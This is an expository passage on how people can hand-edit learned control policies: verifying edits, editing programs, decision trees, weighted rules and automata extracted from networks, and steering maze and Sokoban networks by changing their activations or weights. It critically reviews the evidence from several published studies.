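An inaccurate environment model can make a bad edit look safe. Bartocci and colleagues explicitly assume that the model captures the system's output precisely. The 2019 lunchbox network planned with movements it had learned, and a check that used the same movements could pass a path that hits an obstacle in the real kitchen. Yang and colleagues include the environment in their problem definition, but the check they describe runs only on the plan's automaton. For a quadcopter, the plan is a fixed list of velocities, so that automaton has a single run, which includes no gusts of wind.

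The propositions may also be wrong. In VASO, a language model writes the code that computes them, and Yang and colleagues give an example in which the code left out vertical speed. The rule limited the drone's speed to 1 metre per second. For a command of 0.8 north, 0.6 east and 0.5 upwards, the code calculated √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0, so the plan passed the check. The true speed is 1.12, and the same plan failed the check with hand-written code.

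The researchers found such errors rare, and replacing hand-written code with generated code lowered the final score by less than 1%. That average is weak evidence about any one rule, since a faulty speed function hides every violation that involves climbing. The altitude code in the paper's appendix also looks wrong. It adds up downward velocities, so a climb of 10 metres comes out as −10, which would pass any upper limit. NuSMV did catch the altitude violation, so the code in use presumably corrected the sign somewhere else.

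The last assumption is that the robot carries out each action as planned. The lunchbox automaton, for example, has no state for the robot dropping the banana. Gordon assumes that the actions agents choose always happen and that each agent sees what the others did. VASO's guarantee covers skills that run one after another, but Yang and colleagues say it does not extend to skills that overlap.

The gap between the checked automaton and the agent's behaviour is widest where a neural network shares control, as in ENAP. After the user deletes the branch for bricks on the right, a model checker would correctly report that every rough movement in the remaining automaton goes left, but the arm could still go right because the network also helps control it.

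## Editing learned programs, decision trees and weighted logic rules

The lunchbox robot needed a planner to turn its edited table into movements. A program, a decision tree or a list of rules doesn't need one because it directly specifies an action for each situation. An edit therefore takes effect at once, and a reader can work out exactly where it changes the agent's action. But without a planner, nothing adjusts the remaining rules for the new situations the edit leads the agent into.

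### Three rules and a wet floor

Suppose a robot works on a grid with two rows and six columns. It starts at the left end of the upper row and has to reach a lunchbox at the right end of the lower row. In column 3 of the lower row the floor is wet, and a robot that steps there slips and ends the run. The robot follows three rules:

1. In the upper row, move right if the column number is below 5.
2. In the upper row, move down otherwise.
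3. In the lower row, move right.

The robot walks to column 5, moves down, and reaches the lunchbox on its sixth step. People also walk along the upper row, so a user wants the robot to leave it sooner and lowers the number in rule 1.

| Number in rule 1 | Upper-row cells with a new action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | none | lunchbox after six steps |
| 4 | column 4 | lunchbox after six steps |
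| 3 | columns 3 and 4 | robot steps down onto the wet floor |
| 2 | columns 2, 3 and 4 | robot moves down in column 2, then right onto the wet floor |

Lowering the number to 2 changes the action in three of the twelve cells. The robot visits only one of those three, but every step after column 2 changes, and it then fails under rule 3, which the user did not edit. Rule 3 was always wrong for the cells to the left of the wet floor, but the robot had never gone there, so test runs could not have exposed the fault.

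With a planner, the user would express the same wish as a penalty. In this example, the lunchbox is worth 1, the wet floor is worth −1, the discount is 0.9, and each step into an upper-row cell carries a penalty of 0.05. Leaving the upper row in column 4 is then worth 0.455 and leaving it in column 5 is worth 0.419, so the robot leaves in column 4, the first safe exit. The planner also covers column 2 of the lower row, where it sends the robot back up.

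In exchange, the user can no longer choose the column where the robot turns, as they could with the rules, because the planner chooses it from the costs. If the cost rises above about 0.22 per step, the trip is no longer worth making, and the robot moves down in column 1 and stays there.

### Writing a policy as a program

In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed LEAPS, a method that learns a policy as a short program. The agent acts in Karel, a grid world originally made for teaching programming. It can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. It can also detect whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right is clear, and whether its cell contains a marker. The programs combine these actions and checks with "if", "while" and "repeat" statements.

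Assembling such a program by trial and error is hard, because most random sequences of statements earn no reward. LEAPS therefore learns what programs look like before it sees a task:

1. A generator writes 50,000 random programs, with an average length of about 18 symbols. The learner trains on 35,000 of them.
2. One neural network turns each program into a list of 256 numbers, and another turns the list back into a program. Training rewards them for recovering the text and for recovering a program that behaves the same way. As a result, similar lists tend to stand for programs with similar behaviour.
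3. For a new task, a search procedure draws a batch of lists, turns them into programs and runs them. It then draws the next batch close to the lists that earned the most reward, and repeats.

The neural networks only help to find the program. Once the search ends, the program alone controls the agent, so people can change the agent's behaviour by editing the program's text. On two of six tasks, climbing stairs and finding a way through a maze, the learned programs scored the maximum of 1, and they still did so on grids enlarged to 100 by 100.

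On the other tasks, a person could see the programs' faults by reading the code. In one task, the agent has to add a marker wherever the last row already has one. There are three such places on average, and LEAPS found a program that adds a marker three times and stops, however many places there are.

### What three people did with the programs

Trivedi and colleagues asked three people to improve the learned programs for three of these tasks. All three could program but did not know the Karel language or the tasks. For each task, the researchers had run LEAPS five times and picked the program with the middle score. The participants had 30 minutes for each program. They could first change up to five statements, then started again with a limit of three. Adding, deleting or replacing one action or one control statement counted as one change.

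| Task | Learned program | Up to 3 changes | Up to 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a marker wherever the last row has one | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Deal with a marker in each corner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Pick up the marker in every cell | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The scores after editing are averages over the three people. Trivedi and colleagues report an overall improvement of 97.1% with three changes and 125% with five. Most of this improvement comes from the corner task, where the starting score was so low that the gains were 200% and 268%.

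Scores on the corner task with three changes also varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.35. If each corner is worth a quarter of the score, which fits the learned program's 0.25, the figures match two people solving the task completely and one making no progress.

In the published example of a successful three-change edit, the participant kept the learned program's one instruction for placing a marker, put it and a right turn inside a loop that runs four times, and added an inner loop that moves the agent nine cells forward. This raised the score from 0.25 to 1.

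The number nine ties the edited program to the size of the grid, so on the 100 by 100 grid it would place its markers far from most of the corners. The researchers' own solution works on a grid of any size because the agent walks until a wall blocks its way. The unedited programs for this task averaged 0.45 on both the ordinary grid and the large one, so this edit may have improved the score by making the program somewhat less general. Trivedi and colleagues reported no test of the edited programs on larger grids.

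The experiment shows that people can find useful edits to a learned program in half an hour, but it provides little evidence that they could predict what the edits would do. The editing screen ran each version, showed the agent moving, and displayed the new reward next to the original and the best so far, so a participant could have tried many versions and kept the best. The researchers did not report how many versions each person tried or any predictions made before a run.

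The three-change scores are also probably higher than a newcomer's would be, because everyone had already worked on the same program with a limit of five changes.

### Copying a neural policy into a tree

Search over programs becomes harder as tasks grow, but people often have a neural policy that already does the task well. Distillation trains a simpler structure to imitate it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, call their method INTERPRETER. It produces a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation and ends in an action:

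1. The neural policy plays for 10,000 steps, and the program records each situation together with the chosen action.
2. A standard algorithm called CART fits a tree to these records. It repeatedly picks the question that best separates one action from the others, up to a limit on the size of the tree.
3. The new tree then plays for 10,000 steps, and the neural policy supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. The program adds these records to the old ones and fits another tree.
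4. After ten trees, the program keeps the one that plays best and writes it out as "if" and "else" statements in the programming language Python.

In the third step, the tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations that the neural policy never gets into. If it learned only from the neural policy's play, it would be like the robot whose third rule had never been used on the wet floor. A hand edit also sends the agent into unfamiliar situations, but nobody repeats the third step afterwards. Repeating it with the old neural policy would not help much, because that policy still has the fault the person wanted to remove, and its answers would pull the tree back towards that fault.

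Questions about a single measurement, such as "is the ball's height below 0.3?", were not enough to imitate the Atari players. Kohler and colleagues also allowed questions about the difference between two measurements, such as the player's height minus the ball's height. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the program has 172 measurements. It drops those that never change and keeps 54, which still give 1,431 possible differences.

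With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat the neural policy on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. They failed to control two simulated walking and hopping robots. The trees received the positions of objects directly from the games, so errors in reading the screen did not affect their decisions or complicate editing.

### Corrections to three Atari games

Kohler and colleagues then changed some of the trees by hand. The neural policy for Seaquest had learned to shoot enemies, because the game rewards that, and the tree copied this behaviour. The instruction manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for bringing back the ones they have collected. The researchers added one rule at the top of a 32-node tree, which tells the agent to move up whenever diver_0.x is above 0. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6%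 to 98.5%.

The first effect is easy to predict from the text if the reader knows what the condition means. It literally tests a diver's horizontal position, but the researchers evidently use it as a sign that the submarine has a diver on board. The rule also takes priority over the whole tree. While it applies, the submarine neither shoots nor dodges, and once it stops applying, the old tree takes over from wherever the submarine is. The measure would not detect any problems this causes, because one rescued diver counts as a success even if the submarine sinks soon afterwards. According to the manual, the player should also get as many divers as possible, and an agent that surfaces with each one could do well on the measure without doing so.

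In Pong, the fault was a shortcut that let the agent play by watching the opponent. One of the tree's six questions was about the height of the opponent's paddle, because that height has a 99.9% correlation with the height of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier introduced a version of the game in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and many learned policies fail there. While the opponent stands still, the answer to the question stays the same however the ball moves.

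Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in that one question. The edited tree played as well as before in the ordinary game and avoided the drop in the modified one. Of the three edits, this is the best example of a predictable one, because a reader can derive both results from the text and the correlation. When the two heights move together, the answer to the question hardly changes. When they don't, the paddle now responds to the ball. The researchers tested both the old and new situations, whereas the Seaquest percentage does not cover both. The test of the ordinary game was necessary because a high correlation does not guarantee that the same threshold suits both heights.

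Tennis needed a larger change because no single tree of 16 to 64 nodes matched the neural policy, and the players change sides of the net during the game. The researchers distilled one 32-node tree for each side and wrote a rule that chooses between them by comparing the two players' vertical positions. The combination outscored single trees with 32 and 64 nodes. Two new rounds of distillation produced most of this improvement, so it is better evidence of a person's ability to divide up a task than of the effect of editing a finished tree.

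Kohler and colleagues report no edit that made a game worse, but they present their edits as a showcase, so their results do not show how often an edit does harm. They also found a fault in Kangaroo like the one in Seaquest. The player should climb to rescue a joey, but the learned agent fights monkeys for points. They describe no correction for this fault. A one-line rule might be harder to write for Kangaroo because the agent has to find ladders, not just move up.

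The researchers also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate how easily they could understand, trust and correct four kinds of Pong policy. INTERPRETER's program received the best ratings. The participants didn't edit any policies, so the study measures their confidence that they could correct a program, which can differ from their ability to do so.

### Trees that copy a person's rule

A distilled tree can give the right answers through logic that is awkward to edit. Kohler and colleagues also distilled a human rule for fertilising maize in a simulator. The rule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The tree reproduced the rule's actions with 100% accuracy.

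But the tree does not contain the schedule's dates. Its questions compare quantities such as nitrogen minus days since planting, or nitrogen minus the mass of the plants, with thresholds, and neither 45 nor 80 is among those thresholds. A farmer who wanted the last dose ten days later would have no date to change. The amounts 27, 35 and 54 do appear in the tree, but the questions also use nitrogen, so a smaller first dose could change the answers and therefore the timing or size of later doses. In the original rule, changing one dose does not affect the others, so the tree matches the rule perfectly only as long as nobody edits the tree.

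Among newer systems that learn from demonstrations, the robot controller ENAP is closest to a set of condition-action rules, because each combination of state and symbol leads to a rough movement. However, its developers did not report any edits to it.

### Rules with weights

In the programs and trees above, a rule either applies or does not. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, gave each rule a weight between 0 and 1, expressing the agent's confidence in it. Their method generates all the rules that fit a few simple templates, assigns weights that add up to 1 across the candidate rules for each action, and adjusts the weights by trial and error. Most weights end up near 0, and the few rules that keep larger weights can be read as a policy.

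One of their tasks is a walk beside a cliff. On a 5 by 5 grid, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The cells between them are the cliff. Falling costs 1, arriving earns 1, and every step costs 0.02. The best route goes up one row, along to the right edge, and down. The agent learned these rules:

| Condition | Action | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| in the bottom row | up | 0.982 |
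| above the bottom row | right | 0.990 |
| in the last column | down | 0.561 and 0.411, for two versions of the rule |
| in a column whose number follows itself | left | 0.653 |

No number follows itself, so the last rule never applies, which is how the agent avoids going left. (The first version of "down" also depends on a helper rule with a weight of 0.988, which makes little difference.)

The weights turn into behaviour through a short formula. Let l(a) be the total value that the rules give to action a, and let σ be the sum over all four actions. The probability of choosing a is:

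- l(a) / σ, if σ is at least 1
- l(a) + (1 − σ) / 4, if σ is below 1

At the start, only the rule for "up" applies. The remaining 0.018 (1 − 0.982) is split evenly among all four actions, so the agent goes up with probability 98.65% and takes each other action with probability 0.45%.

At the right edge, two rules apply. "Right" has the value 0.990 and "down" has about 0.965, so the agent goes down only 49% of the time and otherwise walks into the wall. The descent should therefore take about twice as many steps as necessary. From the top right corner, the best possible score is 0.92, for four steps. The calculated score for eight steps is about 0.84, and Jiang and Luo measured 0.81. The gap may come from low-weight rules that their list omits, but a reader of the rules would still have found the fault and roughly predicted its effect on the score.

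The researchers did not edit any rules, but the formula can be used to calculate what an edit would do, as long as the other weights stay fixed.

| Edit | New behaviour | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "left" | none | none |
| Limit "right" to the columns before the last | goes down 97% of the time at the right edge | score of about 0.92 from the top right corner |
| Delete "down" | goes down 0.25% of the time at the right edge | about one run in ten reaches the goal within the 50-step limit |
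| Lower the weight of "up" to 0.5 | goes up 62.5% of the time at the start, and right 12.5% | one run in six falls off the cliff |
| Delete "up" | takes each action 25% of the time at the start | half of the runs fall off the cliff |

The last two rows assume that an agent stays where it is when it walks into the edge of the grid. It can therefore leave the start cell only by going up, or by going right, over the cliff.

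Deleting a rule here removes a reason for its action but does not forbid the action, and the agent is left to choose at random. In Gordon's plans, by contrast, deleting a transition could never make a forbidden action possible. To tell the agent not to do something, a person has to write another rule that favours an alternative, or narrow the condition of the rule that causes the problem, as the edit to "right" does.

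Lowering a rule's weight to express mild doubt also makes the agent act at random some of the time, even when no other rule applies. This follows from the formula, which Jiang and Luo chose because simply dividing each value by the total led to what they call tricky policies. Under that simpler formula, a rule with no competitor would decide the action whether its weight was 0.98 or 0.1, so training did not push the weights of good rules close to 1. Spreading the leftover probability at random does push them up, which makes the learned rules easier to read.

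The rule for "up" is broader than necessary, since the agent needs it only in the starting cell. This does no harm because the run ends if the agent enters any other cell in the bottom row. If someone replaced the cliff with ordinary floor, the agent would still leave the bottom row at once. To make it take the shorter path along that row, a user would have to narrow this rule and add a new one.

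### Rules that depend on other rules

In another of Jiang and Luo's tasks, the agent has to stack four blocks in one column. It invented helper concepts to define its moves. The finished policy moves a block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high. At the start all four blocks lie on the floor, so no rule applies. The agent then picks one of 25 possible moves at random, 12 of which put one block on another, so it needs about two attempts on average to get started.

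After that, the strength of the rule depends on a chain of weights. In the method that Jiang and Luo build on, the confidence in a conclusion is the rule's weight multiplied by the confidence in each of its conditions. The weights along this chain lie between 0.90 and 0.97, but together they give a move a value of only 0.72. With these numbers, the task takes about 4.5 moves, where three would be enough, and the expected score is 0.91, which matches the measured score of 0.910.

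One of the four helper concepts, pred1, is true of a pair when the first is a block and the second is on top of a column. The researchers found no meaningful interpretation for it. Two other helpers use it, one to pick the block to move and the other to pick the column, so its weight counts twice. Lowering that weight from 0.964 to 0.5 would reduce the value of a correct move from 0.72 to 0.19. With one block left to place, the agent would then make a random move about four times out of five, even though the text of the final rule, "move this block there", would not change.

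## Editing a neural policy directly or through an extracted automaton

Jiang and Luo could not interpret one helper concept in their block-stacking policy, although its weight affected almost every move. A neural policy consists almost entirely of numbers that are similarly hard to interpret. To change such a policy by hand, a person can extract an automaton from the network, edit it, and use it in place of the network to choose actions. They can also look for the numbers that produce a behaviour and change them inside the network.

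### Extracting an automaton from a network's memory

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) extracted automata from recurrent networks that play Atari games. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network turns the screen image into a list of features, uses them to update its memory, and chooses an action based on the memory. The memory is a list of 32 numbers that can take any value, so it rarely returns to exactly the same state, and its states can't all be listed in a table.

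The researchers made it finite in five steps:

1. They let the trained network play, with some random moves mixed in, and recorded its features and memory.
2. They trained two small networks, one for the features and one for the memory. Each compresses a list into a code made only of −1, 0 and 1, and then rebuilds the list from the code.
3. They inserted both into the game-playing network, so that all features and memory pass through the codes. The rebuilt lists contain small errors, so they then trained the combined network to match the original network's action probabilities.
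4. They ran the combined network again. Each distinct memory code became an automaton state, each distinct feature code became a symbol, and each transition that occurred became an entry in a table.
5. A standard algorithm merged states that lead to the same actions whatever symbols follow.

The result is a Moore machine, an automaton that assigns an action to each state. The symbols serve as propositions, but nobody has named them.

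A memory code with 64 positions has about 3.4 × 10^30 possible values, but fewer than 400 occurred in Pong, and merging them left three or four states. In the smallest Pong automaton, the next state depends only on the current symbol, so the policy needs no memory. The Bowling automaton has a single symbol, so the agent plays a fixed sequence of actions whatever the screen shows. Freeway needs only one state because the agent goes up at every step.

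Koul and colleagues also tested the method on networks for simple counting tasks whose smallest automata they already knew. They recovered the smallest automaton exactly in 11 of 12 settings.

### Letting the automaton play

Changing "up" to "down" in the Freeway automaton has no more effect by itself than the edit to the lunchbox network that did not plan with its table. Editing the automaton can change the agent's behaviour only after the automaton replaces the network's memory and its choice of actions. Part of the network still turns each image into a symbol, so the user cannot change which images get the same symbol. Replacement can also lower performance before anyone edits the automaton. The ranges below cover four code sizes for each game.

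| Game | Score of the original network | Score of the automaton | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The replacement lowers the score little or not at all in four games, by about half in Breakout, and by between a fifth and two fifths in Space Invaders.

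Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare moments in the games. After clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The version with codes does not press it, and the game times out. Changing anything else about the Breakout policy also involves replacing the network, so the missing button press becomes a side effect of the edit, one the user could hardly have foreseen from the automaton's eight or so states.

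### Deleting branches from an extracted automaton

A small automaton is not necessarily easy to edit. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging an automaton's states combines situations that a person would keep apart. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single merged state handles images with a ghost right beside the player and images with no ghost nearby. A user who changed that state's action to make the player flee would make it flee in both situations.

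The researchers therefore started from the unmerged automaton and simplified only its diagram. For example, they drew a run of states without branches as one arrow. This leaves the decision points, which are the states where the next state depends on the image. One Bowling automaton has 630 states, but only 5 are decision points.

They then edited the automaton to find out which decision points mattered. They deleted the least-used branch at a decision point and sent the automaton down the most-used branch whenever it would have taken the deleted one. If the score stayed within a set tolerance, they kept the deletion and tried the next branch.

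| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

No decision points remained after editing in any of the seven Atari games, so each edited agent plays a fixed sequence of moves without using the screen. In Pong, the original automaton chose among three loops of moves based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but one loop was enough to win every point. Danesh and colleagues compare such a policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

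These deletions show that editing an extracted automaton can work when the automaton itself plays the game. Their effects were not predictable, though, because the researchers found the safe edits by trial. Danesh and colleagues state that analysing the graph is not enough to identify unnecessary decision points, and that someone has to run the modified automaton. Removing all 46 decision points from one Seaquest automaton left the score at 2,580, although a reader of that automaton would reasonably have expected the score to fall.

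An unchanged score is also weak evidence here that an edit had no side effects. In the Atari versions used in these tests, the same actions always lead to the same images, so an agent can win again by replaying a winning sequence without using the screen. If the ball started somewhere else, an agent that ignores the screen would probably miss it, whereas the unedited one might not.

For the same reason, the effects of larger edits to these automata would be hard to predict. One Boxing automaton has 1,274 states and no decision points, even before any deletion, so it amounts to a record of one match. If a user changed the action in the 600th state from a punch to a step back, the later images would differ from the recorded ones, and the table would have no entries for them. Someone would have to decide whether the automaton should continue the old sequence, which responded to an opponent in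 a different position.

CartPole starts from a random position, and its automaton is easier to work with. After the deletions, one of its main states pushes the cart left and the other pushes it right. The automaton switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. A reader can predict that deleting the branch back to "left" would make the automaton push the cart right until the pole falls.

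Lunar Lander also varies from run to run, but its automaton kept 184 decision points, too many for a concise description. In Atari games with random elements, different runs produced largely separate sets of states, so there was again no compact automaton to edit.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited a network without extracting anything from it. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million weights, to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in a 5 by 5 square in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

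Mini and colleagues ran the unedited agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, they could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy.

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an image. They change from image to image, whereas the weights stay the same. Someone who edits an activation therefore has to repeat the edit at every step, and the network returns to normal when they stop. About halfway through the maze network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. By looking at these channels, the researchers found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese.

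They tested this reading by swapping activations between mazes. If the 11 channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze should matter only if the cheese is in a different place there. Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases. Swapping them in from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11% of cases, although there should have been no change if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

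A finer measure, the average change in the agent's move probabilities over all squares, separates the two conditions less clearly. It was 1.26% for swaps with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% for swaps with the cheese in the same place, compared with 0.54% and 0.60% for 11 other channels picked at random. The cheese channels therefore matter more than the others, but they also carry something besides the cheese, which editing them may disturb.

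To redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55, one of these channels, to +5.5. The activation's position in its grid corresponds to a place in the maze, and the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. They chose 5.5 by testing different values on one maze.

They measured success with a score for each target square. Let p₁, p₂ and so on, up to pₙ, be the agent's probabilities of taking each correct step on the direct path of n steps. The score is:

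(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

This score is a typical probability for one step, so it does not fall just because the path is long. For three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.62, but the agent completes the whole path without a mistake only 24% of the time.

On 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. A score of 0.695 does not mean that the agent succeeds in 70% of attempts. If it took each step of a ten-step path correctly with probability 0.695, it would complete the path without a mistake in 2.6% of attempts. The real agent probably arrives more often than that, because it can turn back after a mistake and because the average mixes easy squares with hard ones.

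The edits raised the agent's chances of reaching targets at every distance from the route to the top right corner, but those chances fell with distance and in larger mazes. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found. The edits partly pass the first test, since the agent often goes to the chosen place. A person can predict which way an edit will pull the agent, but has to allow for the corner's pull.

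### Adding and subtracting a goal

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" for a maze. With the agent at the start, they recorded all the activations in the same layer with and without the cheese, and subtracted the second set from the first. They subtracted this vector from the layer's activations while the agent moved through the maze. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of heading for the cheese.

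The vector is the difference that the cheese makes to the activations at the starting square, so subtracting it there gives exactly the activations without cheese, and the rest of the network behaves as if there were none. Elsewhere in the maze, the match is only approximate. In two of the mazes that the researchers show, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but in a third it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

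Adding the vector had no effect on how often the agent sought cheese. A second vector, for the top right corner, showed the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. This result surprised Mini and colleagues, as did the finding that using both vectors at once produced both effects without interference. Their remarks are rare evidence about the third test because they show that researchers who knew the network well foresaw some effects of their edits and were wrong about others.

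### Writing a different plan into a Sokoban player

A neural policy can also contain something like a plan. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes. The network was trained without an environment model or a planner. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

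The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the agent's future moves from these numbers. For each square, one probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Both can also output "never". Each probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k, for each possible output k. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding one of the square's 32 numbers, g, adds up the results, and chooses the output with the highest total. The predicted directions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, and they become more accurate if the agent has to stand still for a few steps before moving.

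To write a different plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the square's numbers:

g_new = g + α · w_k

Here α is the strength of the edit. The edit raises the total for answer k by α times the sum of the squares of k's weights. It can also change the totals for other answers if their weights overlap with those for k.

In a simplified example with two numbers per square, the probe's weights are (1, 0.5) for "right" and (0, 1) for "never", and the square holds (0.2, 1). The weighted sums are 0.7 for "right" and 1 for "never", so the probe outputs "never". Adding the weights for "right" at full strength changes the square to (1.2, 1.5) and the sums to 1.95 and 1.5, so the probe outputs "right". At a strength below 0.4, it would still output "never".

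This arithmetic guarantees the probe's output but not the agent's behaviour. The researchers trained the probe on the finished network, so it might only describe the network, like an extracted automaton that doesn't choose the agent's moves. To test this, they built levels with a short and a long route, where the unedited agent takes the short one. The route is the agent's own in some levels and a box's in others. At every step, they wrote "never" on the squares of the short route. They also wrote the direction of the long route on its first square until the agent or the box had passed it.

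An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. Each figure is an average over five probes and 200 levels.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, trained probes | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
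| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some of these edits worked about as reliably as those to the lunchbox table. The random vectors also succeeded in up to a third of cases, probably because any disturbance on the short route can push the agent off it. Their success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some random vectors worked often and others hardly ever. The difference is clearest for box paths in layer 3, where the edits succeeded in 80.6% of cases and the random vectors in 4.1%.

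The measure also detects some side effects, because an edit that sent the agent the long way and then confused it would have left the level unsolved and counted as a failure. But the levels give the agent few chances to become confused. In the box levels, for example, the other three boxes start next to targets. The 200 levels of each type are also less varied than their number suggests, because they are 25 designs in eight orientations.

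Bush and colleagues could state the intended route before each run, and they got these results using the probes' weights at their original strength, without tuning. Weaker and stronger edits both did worse. Applying the direction to more squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak and harmed when they were strong. The edit therefore has the effect its label suggests up to a point, beyond which the activations no longer resemble any that occurred in training.

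After a successful edit, the probes showed a new route that covered more squares than the researchers had edited. The network filled in the rest, much as a planner recomputes a policy after someone changes a table entry. This is the closest these neural edits come to the lunchbox robot, but the change lasts for only one level, and only while the researchers keep making the edit. The agent's policy stays the same, so it behaves as before on the next level.

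The researchers also tried to improve the agent's play. They built 200 levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target at the entrance to a corridor and blocks the way to another box. Without time to think, the agent solved none of them. Writing a single direction into one of its layers could make it solve such levels, but which direction worked best depended on the layer. In layer 2, the direction for the agent stepping into the corridor worked very well, while the direction for pushing the box aside worked no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box direction worked much better than the agent direction. Both edits have the same aim, and the probes' labels don't indicate which one will work in which layer.

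### Changing the weights that build the plan

The probes turned out to be unnecessary. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels already hold the plan in a similar network trained on 10 by 10 boards. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 describe paths.

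The researchers tested these labels on 10,000 moves by changing the activations to try to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe. Editing the agent channels, which represent the agent's own movement, succeeded in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for a probe. The agent channels score lower because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves that push one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, found that a probe for the boxes' directions affected play more than their other probes did.

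The highest score, 99.7%, came from four channels that hold only the next move. Editing them is reliable but amounts to choosing the move by hand. Editing the planned path can change many later moves but works less often.

The labels are also incomplete, so edits based on them could have side effects. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of the 59 path channels at each step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, although those channels mostly hold short-term information. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 37.

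Because the channels have readable roles, the weights that connect them do too. Some weights extend a path by one square in its own direction, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and others make it turn. A third group makes competing directions at the same square suppress one another until only the strongest remains. Taufeeque and colleagues found all three kinds in four other networks that they trained separately.

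The researchers used this account of the mechanism to predict the agent's behaviour. The network favours short routes only because a short path usually connects the box and the target first, and no number in the plan represents a route's length. They used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes. As expected, both routes then stayed in the plan, whereas normally one would have suppressed the other within a few steps.

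Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the network to plan longer paths. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and its planned paths tended to fade on larger ones. They multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. A simplified calculation shows why stronger weights help. Suppose a path's activation keeps 80% of its strength with each further square. After 10 squares 11% remains, and after 40 squares about 0.01%. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 raises the factor from 0.8 to 1.12, so the path no longer fades.

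This change is permanent, unlike an edit to an activation, and the researchers derived it from what they knew about the weights. The size of the factor is harder to derive because it depends on how quickly paths fade in the real network.

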